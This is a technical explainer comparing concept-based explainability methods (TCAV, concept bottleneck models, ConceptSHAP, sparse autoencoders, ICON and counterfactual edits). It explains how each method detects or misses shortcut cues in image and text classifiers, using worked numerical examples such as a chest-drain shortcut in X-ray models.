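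The TCAV score also depends on the choice of layer. In many networks, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer just before the output. The gradient at that layer, and therefore the derivative, is the same for every input, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Intermediate values require an earlier layer, but the concept has to be recognisable there. In the two image networks that Kim and colleagues examined, linear classifiers could detect colours at every layer, while objects and people became easier to detect in later ones.

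### Testing against chance

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. In the example, the direction (−0.6, 0.8) is at right angles to the drain's CAV, yet it has a TCAV score of 0.4. The opposite direction scores 0.6. Since a random direction is as likely to point one way as the other, meaningless CAVs score 0.5 on average. A score near 0 is therefore informative, because it means that moving towards the concept would lower the output for nearly every input.

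Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless CAVs by fitting the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random examples each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, halving the usual significance threshold because they make multiple comparisons. In one layer of an image network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Among the CAVs in that network that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important concept for zebras.

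With 500 runs, the test can detect very small differences. If the scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.52 would be about 4.5 standard errors above chance. That result would be highly significant but would give little evidence that the concept is important. The test also cannot show that the CAV represents only the drain. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that a classifier trained to separate two sets of examples can pick up signals unrelated to the concept, so cues that accompany the drain can cause false alarms.

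An analyst can also train a relative CAV, where the classifier separates the concept from similar alternatives, such as stripes from dots and mesh, instead of from random pictures. Comparing drain films with films that show other tubes would give a direction closer to "drain rather than other tube". The analyst's choice of pictures can therefore change the score even when the model stays the same. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) consider such scores unreliable for this reason. In *Hide and Seek*, they instead hide the concept in the picture and measure the change in output.

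### Why the score appeals to a person debugging a model

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to need little expertise in machine learning, work for any concept the user can illustrate, leave the model unchanged and summarize a whole class in one number. Someone looking for a shortcut usually starts with a suspicion in words, such as "it's using the drain", which TCAV lets them express as a calculation.

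The usual alternative in 2017 was a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels the output is most sensitive to. Each map covers one picture, so a person has to look at many of them and guess what they have in common. To test how well people do this, Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs with captions that named the object, sometimes wrongly, and showed saliency maps from two of the networks to 50 people. People correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

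The same paper gives an example of how a named concept can help with debugging. A model graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina, and it often graded mild cases (1) as moderate (2). For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. A doctor who saw the results said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less importance at grade 1. Too much weight on aneurysms is a specific, plausible explanation for the errors, but confirming it would take a counterfactual test on photographs with the aneurysms edited out.

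### Bottleneck models return a weight

Developers can also make a model compute its answer from named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict a list of concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predict the answer from that list. If the second stage is linear, each concept has a weight for each class. A user can overwrite one predicted concept and see how the answer changes. A probe on an ordinary network does not allow this, because it is unclear how to alter the activations to change only that concept. However, developers need concept labels for the training data and have to train the model in this form from the start.

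Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed both requirements by adding the bottleneck to a finished network. They fitted a CAV for each concept in a library, using 50 pairs of images per concept. They then measured how far each input's activations extend along each CAV, and trained a sparse linear model, in which many weights are zero, to predict the class from those measurements. If $c_i(x)$ is the measurement for concept $i$, the score for class $k$ is

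$$g_k(x) = b_k + \sum_i w_{k,i}\, c_i(x)$$

The weight $w_{k,i}$ is the concept's attribution for the class. If there are no labelled pictures of a concept, CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, can produce the concept's vector from a written description. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found this less reliable for specialised concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

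These weights belong to the new linear model, which learned from the correct answers and not from the original model's outputs, so the two models can use different rules. On a set of skin lesions, the bottleneck nearly matched the original with only eight concepts (an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.963). On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy dropped from 70% to 52%, so the models gave different answers on at least 18% of the pictures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a hybrid that uses the original activations alongside the concepts. It raised accuracy to 68%, but it lets information about a cue influence the answer without passing through the named concept. They warn that even the plain version's weights may not equal the concepts' causal effects.

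High accuracy does not show that the bottleneck's concepts match their names. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) reports competitive accuracy even after replacing the concept directions with random ones. If a network's activations vary in only a limited number of dimensions, enough random measurements are sufficient to reconstruct them, so the final predictor can solve the task without any meaningful concepts. Even properly fitted directions can fail if the concept examples come from a different kind of picture. A large weight on "drain" therefore means little until someone has checked that the drain measurement rises when a drain appears on the hospital's own films.

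Even so, people can use such weights to improve a model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built nine tasks in which the training pictures paired one class with a misleading cue; every keyboard, for instance, appeared with a cat. Thirty volunteers, mostly machine-learning practitioners and researchers, saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class and removed those that made no sense to them. They took about 34 seconds per task and removed 3.65 concepts on average. Accuracy on the affected class, in new pictures without the cue, rose from 62% to 72%, whereas removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60%. Retraining on pictures from the new setting raised accuracy further, to 82%, but the volunteers needed no such pictures.

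### ConceptSHAP returns a share of accuracy

Neither a TCAV score nor a weight indicates whether the analyst's list of concepts leaves out something important. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, address this with a completeness score. They keep only the information about how strongly each concept appears in the activations, train a small network to reconstruct the activations from it, and pass the result through the rest of the original model. If $A(C)$ is the best accuracy obtained this way from a set of concepts $C$, $A$ is the original model's accuracy and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing, the completeness score is

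$$\eta(C) = \frac{A(C) - r}{A - r}$$

ConceptSHAP divides this score among the concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. A concept's share is the average amount it adds to completeness over all the orders in which an analyst could add the $m$ concepts:

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

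Suppose completeness is 0.6 with the drain alone, 0.7 with the visible edge of the collapsed lung alone, and 0.9 with both. The drain adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.4. The edge adds 0.7 or 0.3, for a share of 0.5. The drain gets credit for information it shares with the edge, even though the calculation never adds a drain to a film or removes one. A single-class version uses only the inputs from that class.

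Yeh and colleagues' method also finds the concepts itself. It searches for directions that give high completeness, and favours those whose closest examples resemble each other. On film reviews that a network had classified as positive or negative, it found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. One was direct condemnation, with words such as "worst" and "awful", and had a share of 0.280. Another was milder negative phrasing, with words such as "not" and "too", and had a share of 0.306.

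The researchers then added phrases typical of each concept to the end of the test reviews, which comes close to a counterfactual test. The condemning phrases lowered the average output from 0.516 to 0.103, but the milder ones lowered it only to 0.364. The milder concept had the larger share but less than half the effect. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps the model recognise weakly negative reviews, which would raise its contribution to accuracy. A tester who used ConceptSHAP to predict the effect of adding a phrase would have ranked these two concepts in the wrong order.

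### Methods that discover their concepts

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that methods that discover concepts without labels usually have two stages. The first stage finds directions that can approximately rebuild the activations, and the second estimates how much each direction matters to the output. A person then names the directions by looking at the pictures or image regions in which they are strongest. Because the naming comes last, these methods are useful in audits for cues that nobody has thought of.

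Analysts often find the directions by matrix factorisation. They stack the activations from many image regions into a table $Z$ and approximate it as a product $VU$. Each row of $U$ is a direction, and each entry of $V$ is the amount of one direction in one region. Non-negative factorisation allows no negative amounts, so the directions tend to represent parts that add up to the whole. ICE and CRAFT, two methods for image classifiers, use non-negative factorisation. ICE calculates a direction's contribution to a class logit by multiplying the direction's average amount in the picture by its weight for that class. For example, an average amount of 0.5 and a weight of 4 would add 2 to the logit.

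Calculating the contribution is harder when the rest of the model is not linear. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare three rules:

- **Insertion** adds the concept to an empty baseline and measures the change in output.
- **Occlusion** sets the concept to zero, leaves the others in place and measures the change.
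- **Gradient-times-input** multiplies the amount of the concept by the slope of the output.

The attribution methods give identical scores in a linear model, but in other models their scores can differ even in sign. If $a_1$ in the two-unit example were a discovered concept, insertion and occlusion would both give $a_1$ a score of +8 for the film at (4, 1), while gradient-times-input would give it −8.

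The directions rebuild the activations only approximately, so these scores explain the model's output on the rebuilt activations, which can differ from its real output. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja argue that researchers have often overestimated how well such explanations match the model. When they replaced the concepts' importance scores with random numbers, the check introduced with ICE still showed perfect agreement, because it does not use those scores. Many visually convincing explanations proved unfaithful under a simpler check that does use the scores.

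Concept relevance propagation, introduced in 2023, treats the network's existing channels as concepts, as Kůr and colleagues note. A channel is a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the picture. The calculation starts with the model's output for one input and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it. A channel's score is the amount of relevance that reaches it. The analyst needs the model's weights and has to work out what each channel responds to.

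A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained on the activations at one layer. It converts the activations into a list of features and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Each feature has the value

$$z_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot a + \beta_i)$$

where the weights $w_i$ and the offset $\beta_i$ come from training. A penalty during training keeps most features at zero for any given input, in the hope that each one will represent a single recognisable thing. The features have no built-in importance, so the analyst has to estimate their effects separately, for example by setting one to zero and running the rest of the model. Researchers developed these autoencoders mainly for large language models and have recently applied them to image models. Kůr and colleagues cite a benchmark, SAEBench, in which better results on the standard technical measures did not always make the features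 more useful in practice.

### The methods compared

Each method explains an existing model unless otherwise noted in the table. Averaging the scores for individual inputs can usually give a score for a class, but it can hide a cue that matters in only a few pictures.

| Method | What the analyst supplies | What it explains | What it returns | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Concept examples, a comparison set, a layer and access to gradients | A class | Share of inputs for which a small push would raise the output | Sensitivity, sign only |
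| Concept bottleneck model | Concept labels for the training data and a newly trained model | A class, or one input after multiplying by the concept's value | Weight of each concept | Weight in the model itself |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | Concept examples or descriptions, activations and labelled cases | A class | Weight of each concept | Weight in a new predictor |
| ConceptSHAP | A layer, the rest of the model and labelled cases; names come afterwards | All classes or one | Share of the completeness score | Share of recoverable accuracy |
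| Matrix factorisation | A layer, the rest of the model and sample inputs; names come afterwards | One input, or a class by averaging | Directions with importance scores | Effect on the rebuilt output, or sensitivity |
| Concept relevance propagation | The model's weights and a layer; names come afterwards | One input, or a class by averaging | Relevance of each channel | Share of one output |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many activations from one layer and the rest of the model; names come afterwards | One input, or a class by averaging | Features with estimated effects | Effect or sensitivity, depending on the rule |

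## Why a high concept score need not mean reliance

Suppose an image model has two internal signals, one for a hospital's tag in the corner of a film and one for a lesion. Its output is twice the lesion signal, so the gradient in (tag, lesion) coordinates is (0, 2) for every film. An analyst collects tagged films to fit a CAV for the tag, but these films come from a hospital with sicker patients and so tend to show lesions too. The fitted vector may then be (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). The sensitivity along it is 0 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for every film, so the TCAV score, the share of films with a positive sensitivity, is 100%. Yet adding a tag to a film moves the activations only along (1, 0), where the sensitivity is zero, so the output does not change.

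The score is a false alarm because the model does not use the cue. Refitting the CAV with new random films would not reveal the error, since the tagged films would still show more lesions than the random ones.

The same fault can make the score miss a cue that the model does use. Suppose the output is the tag signal plus twice the lesion signal, so that a tag raises it. If the tagged examples show fewer lesions than the comparison films, the vector may be (0.8, −0.6). The sensitivity is then 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the TCAV score is 0.

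In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a CAV entangled if it also points towards examples of another concept. They recommend measuring the angles between the CAVs of related concepts and checking whether the similarities make sense. In the tag example, the cosine of the angle between the tag's vector and a clean lesion vector is 0.6, whereas a clean tag vector would give 0. An analyst has to think of the lesion before making this comparison. Nicolson and colleagues applied their checks to an earlier use of CAVs in melanoma diagnosis and found that entanglement made the results uninterpretable.

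### The comparison examples

A CAV depends as much on the examples without the concept as on those with it. The simplest way to compute one is to subtract the average activations of the comparison films from those of the concept films. Suppose the tagged films average (1.0, 0.8). For the model that ignores the tag, three comparison sets give these results:

| Comparison films | Average activations | CAV | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
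|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer lesions than the tagged films | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.2 | 100% |
| Equally many lesions | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.8, 0) | 0 | 0% |
| More lesions | (0.2, 1.4) | (0.8, −0.6) | −1.2 | 0% |

Only the middle row gives the right direction, and even there the score is misleading. TCAV counts only positive sensitivities, so it treats a sensitivity of exactly zero like a negative one.

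Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, call the choice of comparison examples "rather arbitrary" and show how much can depend on it. They deliberately manipulated the CAV in an image network trained on small photographs, and could push the sensitivities of chosen classes towards either sign. They present this attack as a worst case, and an analyst who wasn't trying to manipulate the results would presumably distort them less. But Nicolson and colleagues found that an ordinary change of comparison set could substantially change what a CAV meant in the melanoma task.

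Matching the two sets on everything except the tag would solve the problem. The closest match is the same film with and without a tag, and *Navigating Neural Space* uses such pairs to establish the true direction of a concept. However, an analyst who can paste a tag onto a film can run the model on both versions and compare the outputs without computing a CAV.

### Directions that separate and directions that describe

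Even well-matched sets can give the wrong vector if the analyst fits it with a classifier, as in standard TCAV. Suppose exposure raises or lowers the tag and lesion signals together. The tag signal alone then separates the sets poorly, because an untagged bright film can have a higher tag signal than a tagged dark one. Subtracting the lesion signal cancels the effect of exposure, so the best classifier's vector points along (1, −1). For the model that ignores the tag, the sensitivity along this vector is −1.41 at every film, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that tags lower the output.

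*Navigating Neural Space* proposes pattern-based CAVs as a fix. The analyst predicts the activations from the concept, rather than the concept from the activations. When the concept is either present or absent, this gives the difference between the average activations with and without it. If exposure is unrelated to the tag, it averages out, leaving (1, 0).

To test the idea, the researchers generated pictures of birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a particular wing, with all other parts random. A model can only succeed by using the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs gave the greatest possible distance from 0.5 in all three networks. Classifier-based CAVs gave a smaller distance in two of them, partly missing cues that the models had to be using.

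The direction also matters when developers use a CAV to correct a model. The researchers took a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to use a planted timestamp and retrained it with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV. Before correction, its accuracy on pictures with a timestamp was 28%. The best classifier-based CAV raised this to 37% and the pattern-based one to 69%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 82% to 80%. Correction worked less well in other networks. In one, the pattern-based correction raised accuracy on pictures with a timestamp from 54% to 73% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 8 points.

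Pattern-based CAVs do not help when the tagged films actually show more lesions, because the difference between the averages then includes the lesions. *Navigating Neural Space* leaves correlated concepts to future work.

### Concepts that stand in for each other

Correlated concepts cause a different problem in concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use them to predict the answer. These models do use a concept's weight to calculate the answer, but the concept's name may not describe what the model detects. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher removed the bill from a photograph of a bird, and their model still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape. Two of the three predictions remained when they removed the whole head.

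They then generated pictures of solid shapes in which a torus and an icosphere, a ball with triangular faces, appeared either together or not at all. On new pictures in which the two shapes appeared independently, the model's accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. It had apparently learned to find the torus and used it to predict both shapes. With plenty of training data, accuracy on the icosphere dropped only when the correlation between the shapes reached about 0.9, but with less data it dropped at lower correlations.

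Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, measured how widespread this is by masking parts of pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, covering the relevant part of a bird changed a concept's predicted value by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The model could still predict the tail's colour with the tail covered, probably from the head and body. The gap was larger (0.144 against 0.095) in photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were whole objects such as bowls and spoons.

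If such a model gives "tail colour" a large weight, an auditor might report that it relies on the tail. That would be a false alarm, because editing the tail would hardly change the output, and the auditor would also miss the model's reliance on the head and body. Masking may have had a small effect for another reason, since a black patch is unlike anything in the training pictures and could itself affect predictions. But Raman and colleagues got similar results when they filled the masks with average values instead.

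Concept predictions can depend on unrelated parts of a picture even when the concepts are uncorrelated in the training data. Raman and colleagues trained models on simple pictures in which every shape was independent of the others. The models predicted the concepts perfectly, but changes outside a concept's own region, chosen to shift its predicted value as much as possible, could move that value by at least 0.4, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. More varied training data made concept predictions more robust to ordinary changes elsewhere in the picture, but neither stronger regularisation nor training on adversarial pictures prevented the worst-case shifts without lowering accuracy.

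### Information that a model holds but does not use

A concept can have a clean direction and an accurate name and still have no effect on the model's output. Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026), in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, looked for shortcut concepts in an image model trained on biased data, then found the same concepts in a model trained without the bias. The patterns were still separable and spatially coherent in the second model, and they predicted the answer again when the researchers restored the bias in the audit data. A score based on how well a concept separates or predicts can therefore rise because the audit data have changed, even if the model has not.

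Gröbner and colleagues also weakened the image regions that carried the shortcut and found that this changed the model's reliance. That result is better evidence that the model uses the shortcut than the concept's separability is.

Brown and colleagues found that their chest X-ray models showed very different disparities despite encoding age about equally well. To test whether models that encode age more accurately also perform less equally across ages, they varied how strongly the models encoded age. They gave each model a second output that predicts the patient's age, and during training they multiplied the signal from this output by a positive number to strengthen the encoding or a negative number to weaken it. They trained five models with each of 25 multipliers, for a total of 125 models per dataset.

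On the original data for fluid around the lungs, the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and unfairness was −0.22, a weak sign of a shortcut. Exaggerating the link between age and disease in the training data strengthened the correlation to −0.67, while removing the link left it at 0.12, which was not statistically significant. In the same test on models for enlarged hearts, unfairness rose as the models encoded race more strongly (0.47). Some of those models were fairer than the original without performing worse.

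This test requires many retrained models, so it evaluates a training procedure more than any single finished model. It also detects shortcuts by their effect on fairness, so it would miss a shortcut that harmed every age group equally.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only three models: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict an attribute such as sex. The method ranks image regions by their importance to each model. If the audited model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's, the audited model may be using sex as a shortcut. This evidence is correlational, because a disease and a sex difference can appear in the same part of the body.

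### Scoring concepts jointly

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that many false alarms arise because analysts score one concept at a time. If the correlation between tags and lesions is 0.6, the tag alone explains 36% of the variation in an output that depends only on lesions. Once the analysis has accounted for lesions, the tag explains nothing. ICON applies this reasoning to a whole layer:

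1. The analyst labels a set of audit images with every available concept and the correct answer.
2. The method finds the weighted mixture of these labels and the weighted mixture of activations that vary together most strongly. It removes what they explain and repeats the search until little remains.
3. Within each mixture, it ranks the labels by weight and credits each one only with variation that higher-ranked labels have not already explained.
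4. It adds up each concept's credits and reports the variation that no label explains.

Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without a microscope-lens artifact, then audited it on nine datasets in which the artifact's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe's score for the artifact rose with the correlation and reached 12% of the total for all concepts and classes. Scores from ordinary and pattern-based CAVs stayed high throughout, while ICON's stayed below 1% in the last two layers. But ICON's score for the artifact did rise, to 43% of the total at the output, when the researchers planted the artifact in up to 90% of the melanoma pictures used for training.

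In simulations with known answers, ICON's error in the layer before the output was 0.22, where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement. The best alternative's error was 0.39. At the output itself, a standard regression measure did about as well as ICON (0.14 for regression, 0.15 for ICON), so an analyst who only cares about the output may not need ICON, which is more elaborate.

Two studies of brain scans applied ICON to models whose reliance on shortcuts was unknown. One model distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. After the model was retrained on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy dropped to 53%. The drop supports ICON's attribution, though the balanced sample was also smaller, which may account for some of the drop.

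The other model predicted a person's age. A probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age itself, but ICON gave both almost no importance. In independent statistical tests, the predictions depended on three concepts beyond age, the same three that ICON had ranked highest, and showed no significant dependence on employment status or sex.

ICON reduces false alarms but may miss more cases of real reliance. When two concepts overlap, it attributes all their shared influence to the stronger one, so it may not detect a model's smaller but real reliance on the weaker one. If the chest-drain model uses both the drain and the edge of the collapsed lung, ICON could attribute most of the drain's influence to the edge. ICON also assumes that activations represent concepts linearly, and it cannot identify a cue that nobody labelled. Rane and colleagues recommend following up its findings with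 targeted tests.

### The choice of layer

An analyst can also get a false alarm or a miss by choosing the wrong layer. In the skin-cancer experiment, the microscope artifact was visible in the early layers of both the clean model and the model that used it as a shortcut. Four layers before the output, the clean model had already filtered it out. A high score in an early layer may therefore mean only that the network has detected something in the image.

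A CAV from one layer may have no exact equivalent in another. A common type of unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Raising its input by 1 raises the output by 1 if the input was 2, but has no effect if it was −2. No single vector in the next layer can reproduce both results. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend computing CAVs at several layers. They also show that a CAV can depend on position, so one fitted to stripes on the left of a picture may represent "stripes on the left". Similarly, a CAV fitted to a tag that always appears in the same corner might miss tags elsewhere.

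The location of a cue's influence also changes with depth. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) ran image classifiers on pairs of pictures with and without a cue, such as the water behind a bird. They picked one layer at a time, replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free picture, and ran the remaining layers. If this produced the cue-free output, they could still remove the cue's influence at its original location.

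In 86% to 93% of the image-cue pairs, it eventually became impossible to withdraw the cue's influence in this way. This happened at a median depth of 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and the type of network. By then the influence had spread to other activations, such as the summary token that some networks use to collect information from the whole picture.

An analyst who examines only the cue's original location in a late layer could thus miss a cue that still determines the answer. The cue's influence is still reversible, since replacing all the activations in any layer with those from the cue-free picture would necessarily produce the cue-free output. The finding does not rule out using TCAV in late layers, because a CAV can include activations from every location.

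### Gradients that vanish or mislead

TCAV measures the slope of the output at the activations of real inputs, and a shortcut can make that slope zero. Suppose a model's output is 10 times the sum of the tag and lesion signals, but can never exceed 10. A film with a tag signal of 1 and a lesion signal of 0.5 would score 15 without the limit, so a small push in any direction leaves the output at 10 and the sensitivity is zero. Removing the tag would halve the output to 5. If most positive films carry a tag, most of them may have zero sensitivity for the same reason, and TCAV will miss the shortcut because the tag's large effect keeps the output at its limit.

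Slopes can also cause false alarms, as in the earlier two-unit example, where a slight push towards "drain" raised the output but a full-sized step lowered it. Slopes can differ even among pictures that the network classifies the same way. Kim and colleagues altered random noise and ordinary photographs until a network classified nearly all of them as zebras. The TCAV scores for "striped" on these pictures had a different distribution from those on real zebras. Kim and colleagues suggest using such differences to detect attacks. The differences also mean that a score describes only the kind of input on which the analyst computed it.

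Chance can also decide whether a concept with almost no influence gets a TCAV score of 100% or 0. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the counting of signs. For the model that ignores the tag, a nearly perfect vector of (1, 0.001) gives every film a sensitivity of 0.002, so the TCAV score is 100%. A vector of (1, −0.001) gives a score of 0. More examples bring the vector closer to (1, 0), but chance still determines whether its second component is positive or negative.

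Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, so a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half. With the curve's steepness set to 1, the two nearly perfect vectors both score almost exactly 0.5. The entangled vector from the first example, with a sensitivity of 1.2, still scores 0.88. Smoothing makes weak results more stable, but it cannot correct a vector that points in the wrong direction.

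### Checking discovered concepts

Methods that discover their own concepts do not need someone to choose examples, but their importance scores can also be wrong. One check is whether the concepts and their scores together reproduce the model's output. Kumar and Ahuja tested such checks by starting with an explanation that is correct by construction, because it is taken directly from the model's last layer, and then randomising it.

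ConceptSHAP's check, which trains a small network to rebuild the activations, ranked explanations wrongly. In one version, the rebuilt output matched the model's top answer 9% of the time for the correct explanation and 98% of the time for a completely random one. Kumar and Ahuja's check, SURF, multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance, adds up the results and compares the totals with the model's outputs for every class. When they randomised only the importance scores, the rank correlation between the rebuilt and real outputs dropped from 1 to 0.13, but agreement on the top answer remained at 97.5%, so an auditor who checked only the top answer would hardly have noticed that the scores were random.

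Another common check is to delete the highest-scoring concepts and see whether the model's performance falls. Kumar and Ahuja consider this unreliable because setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely and may disturb other concepts. It can also produce a combination of activations that no real picture would, and the network's output for that combination may be weak evidence of how it handles real pictures.

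## How counterfactual tests measure reliance and where they fail

In a counterfactual test, the tester changes the picture or text itself and leaves the network's activations alone. For the chest-drain model, the procedure is:

1. Choose a cue and the answer it might favour, here a drain and "collapsed lung".
2. Take a set of films and make a second version of each that differs only in the cue. The tester can remove a drain, insert one, or swap it for something similar, such as a feeding tube.
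3. Check that the correct answer is the same for both versions, and discard edits that failed.
4. Run the model on both versions and record the difference in its output.
5. Average the differences, calculate a confidence interval, and count how often the model's answer changed.

If $x_i^{+}$ is film $i$ with the cue, $x_i^{-}$ is the same film without it, and $f$ is the model's output, the average effect over $n$ films is

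$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[f(x_i^{+}) - f(x_i^{-})\big]$$

An approximate 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is $\bar d \pm 1.96\, s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose a drain raises the predicted probability by 0.12 on average across 100 films, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The interval then runs from 0.06 to 0.18. Each film serves as its own control, so differences between patients cancel out. They would not cancel if the tester compared 100 films with drains to 100 other films without them.

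The rate of changed answers is easy to understand but can mislead if reported alone. A fall in the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.60 doesn't change the answer, while a much smaller fall from 0.51 to 0.49 can. Wang and Lu therefore count a cue as evidence whenever removing it lowers the score of the model's original answer by more than a set threshold, even if the answer stays the same.

The measured effect of a cue also depends on whether the change is expressed in probability or log-odds. If a drain multiplies the model's odds by 7.4, the predicted probability rises from 50% to 88% on one film but only from 93% to 99% on another. The average change in probability therefore depends on the films' starting probabilities, even though the model gives the drain the same weight in both. The change in log-odds is the same for both films and can be compared directly with the logarithm of the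 cue's likelihood ratio.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues defined the quantity that such a test estimates. For a concept $C$ that is either present (1) or absent (0) in an image $I$, the causal concept effect is

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, and $do$ means setting the concept rather than selecting images that already have it. The average paired difference $\bar d$ estimates this effect if the edits change only $C$ and the films are representative of the population of interest.

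Goyal and colleagues show why $do$ matters by training a network to classify pictures of a single red or green bar as horizontal or vertical. In one training set, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. Recolouring a bar had no effect on the output, yet the average "horizontal" output was 0.21 higher for red bars than for green ones. A perfect classifier that ignored colour would produce almost the same gap, because 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones were horizontal. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical ones were red, the network did use colour. Recolouring a bar changed the output by 0.58, while the average outputs for red and green bars differed by 1.00.

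Recolouring a bar is an exact edit. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a generator, a network that produces images, to make the pairs. Drawing both pictures from scratch gave estimates close to the true effect, such as 0.59 when it was 0.58. Redrawing an existing picture in the other colour gave only 0.30. Results were similar for photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in, where the true effect was 0.694. Drawing from scratch gave 0.651 and redrawing gave 0.345. A poor edit can therefore make a shortcut look half as strong as it is. But pictures drawn from scratch don't help explain why a model got a particular set of real cases wrong.

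Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on a generator. Changing the object that defines the class should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless, randomly assigned label should have almost none. In a test on coloured digits, the first change had an effect of 0.152, out of a possible 0.2 or so, and the second had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, but passing both does not prove them right.

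### Ways of making the edit

In text, the simplest edits use templates, which are sentences with slots. A tester might compare "The man is sleeping" with "The man is not awake" to vary a negation without changing the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava consider templates effective for targeted tests but brittle. People can edit natural sentences more flexibly, but someone has to write every pair, although language models can now do much of this writing.

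Researchers have other ways to change a cue in an image. If they assembled the images from parts, as with the pasted objects and Wang and Lu's birds, they can reassemble them without the cue. Masking covers the cue with black, noise or a blur, and requires knowing only the cue's location. Generative editing redraws part or all of an image to match an instruction. For example, *RoentMod* (2025) describes a free tool that adds a chosen finding to a real chest X-ray from a written prompt. Its results suggest that leading models that diagnose several chest conditions at once may use shortcuts.

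### A worked case in text

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK system carries out the whole procedure for text classifiers, including the search for cues. On MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, the language model GPT-4o read training pairs without their labels and proposed surface patterns that recurred in them. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether the two sentences share more than two words, so that every pattern could be checked automatically on every example. Of 625 proposals, 172 remained after the system merged near-duplicates and repaired or rejected faulty rules.

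The system then tested whether each pattern accompanied one answer more often than chance would explain, corrected for the number of tests, and repeated the test on pairs it had set aside. It kept the ten patterns with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision. Next, it looked at pairs that contained a pattern but whose correct answer differed from the one the pattern usually accompanies. A model that uses the pattern should give the usual answer, which is wrong on these pairs, more often than it does on pairs without the pattern. All ten patterns passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa.

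GPT-4o then edited the patterns out with as few changes as possible. The rule itself confirmed that a pattern was gone, and a second language model judged whether the sentences still had the same relation. A person who reviewed 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from a set of online comments, found that 94 had preserved the correct answer and 98 had removed the pattern. To confirm a cue, the system required a paired t-test with p below 0.01 and an average fall of more than 3 percentage points in the probability of the answer that the cue suggests. These are six of the ten results, with the size of the fall in BERT:

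| Cue | Answer it suggests | Odds ratio in the data | Fall after removal (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Agreement | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
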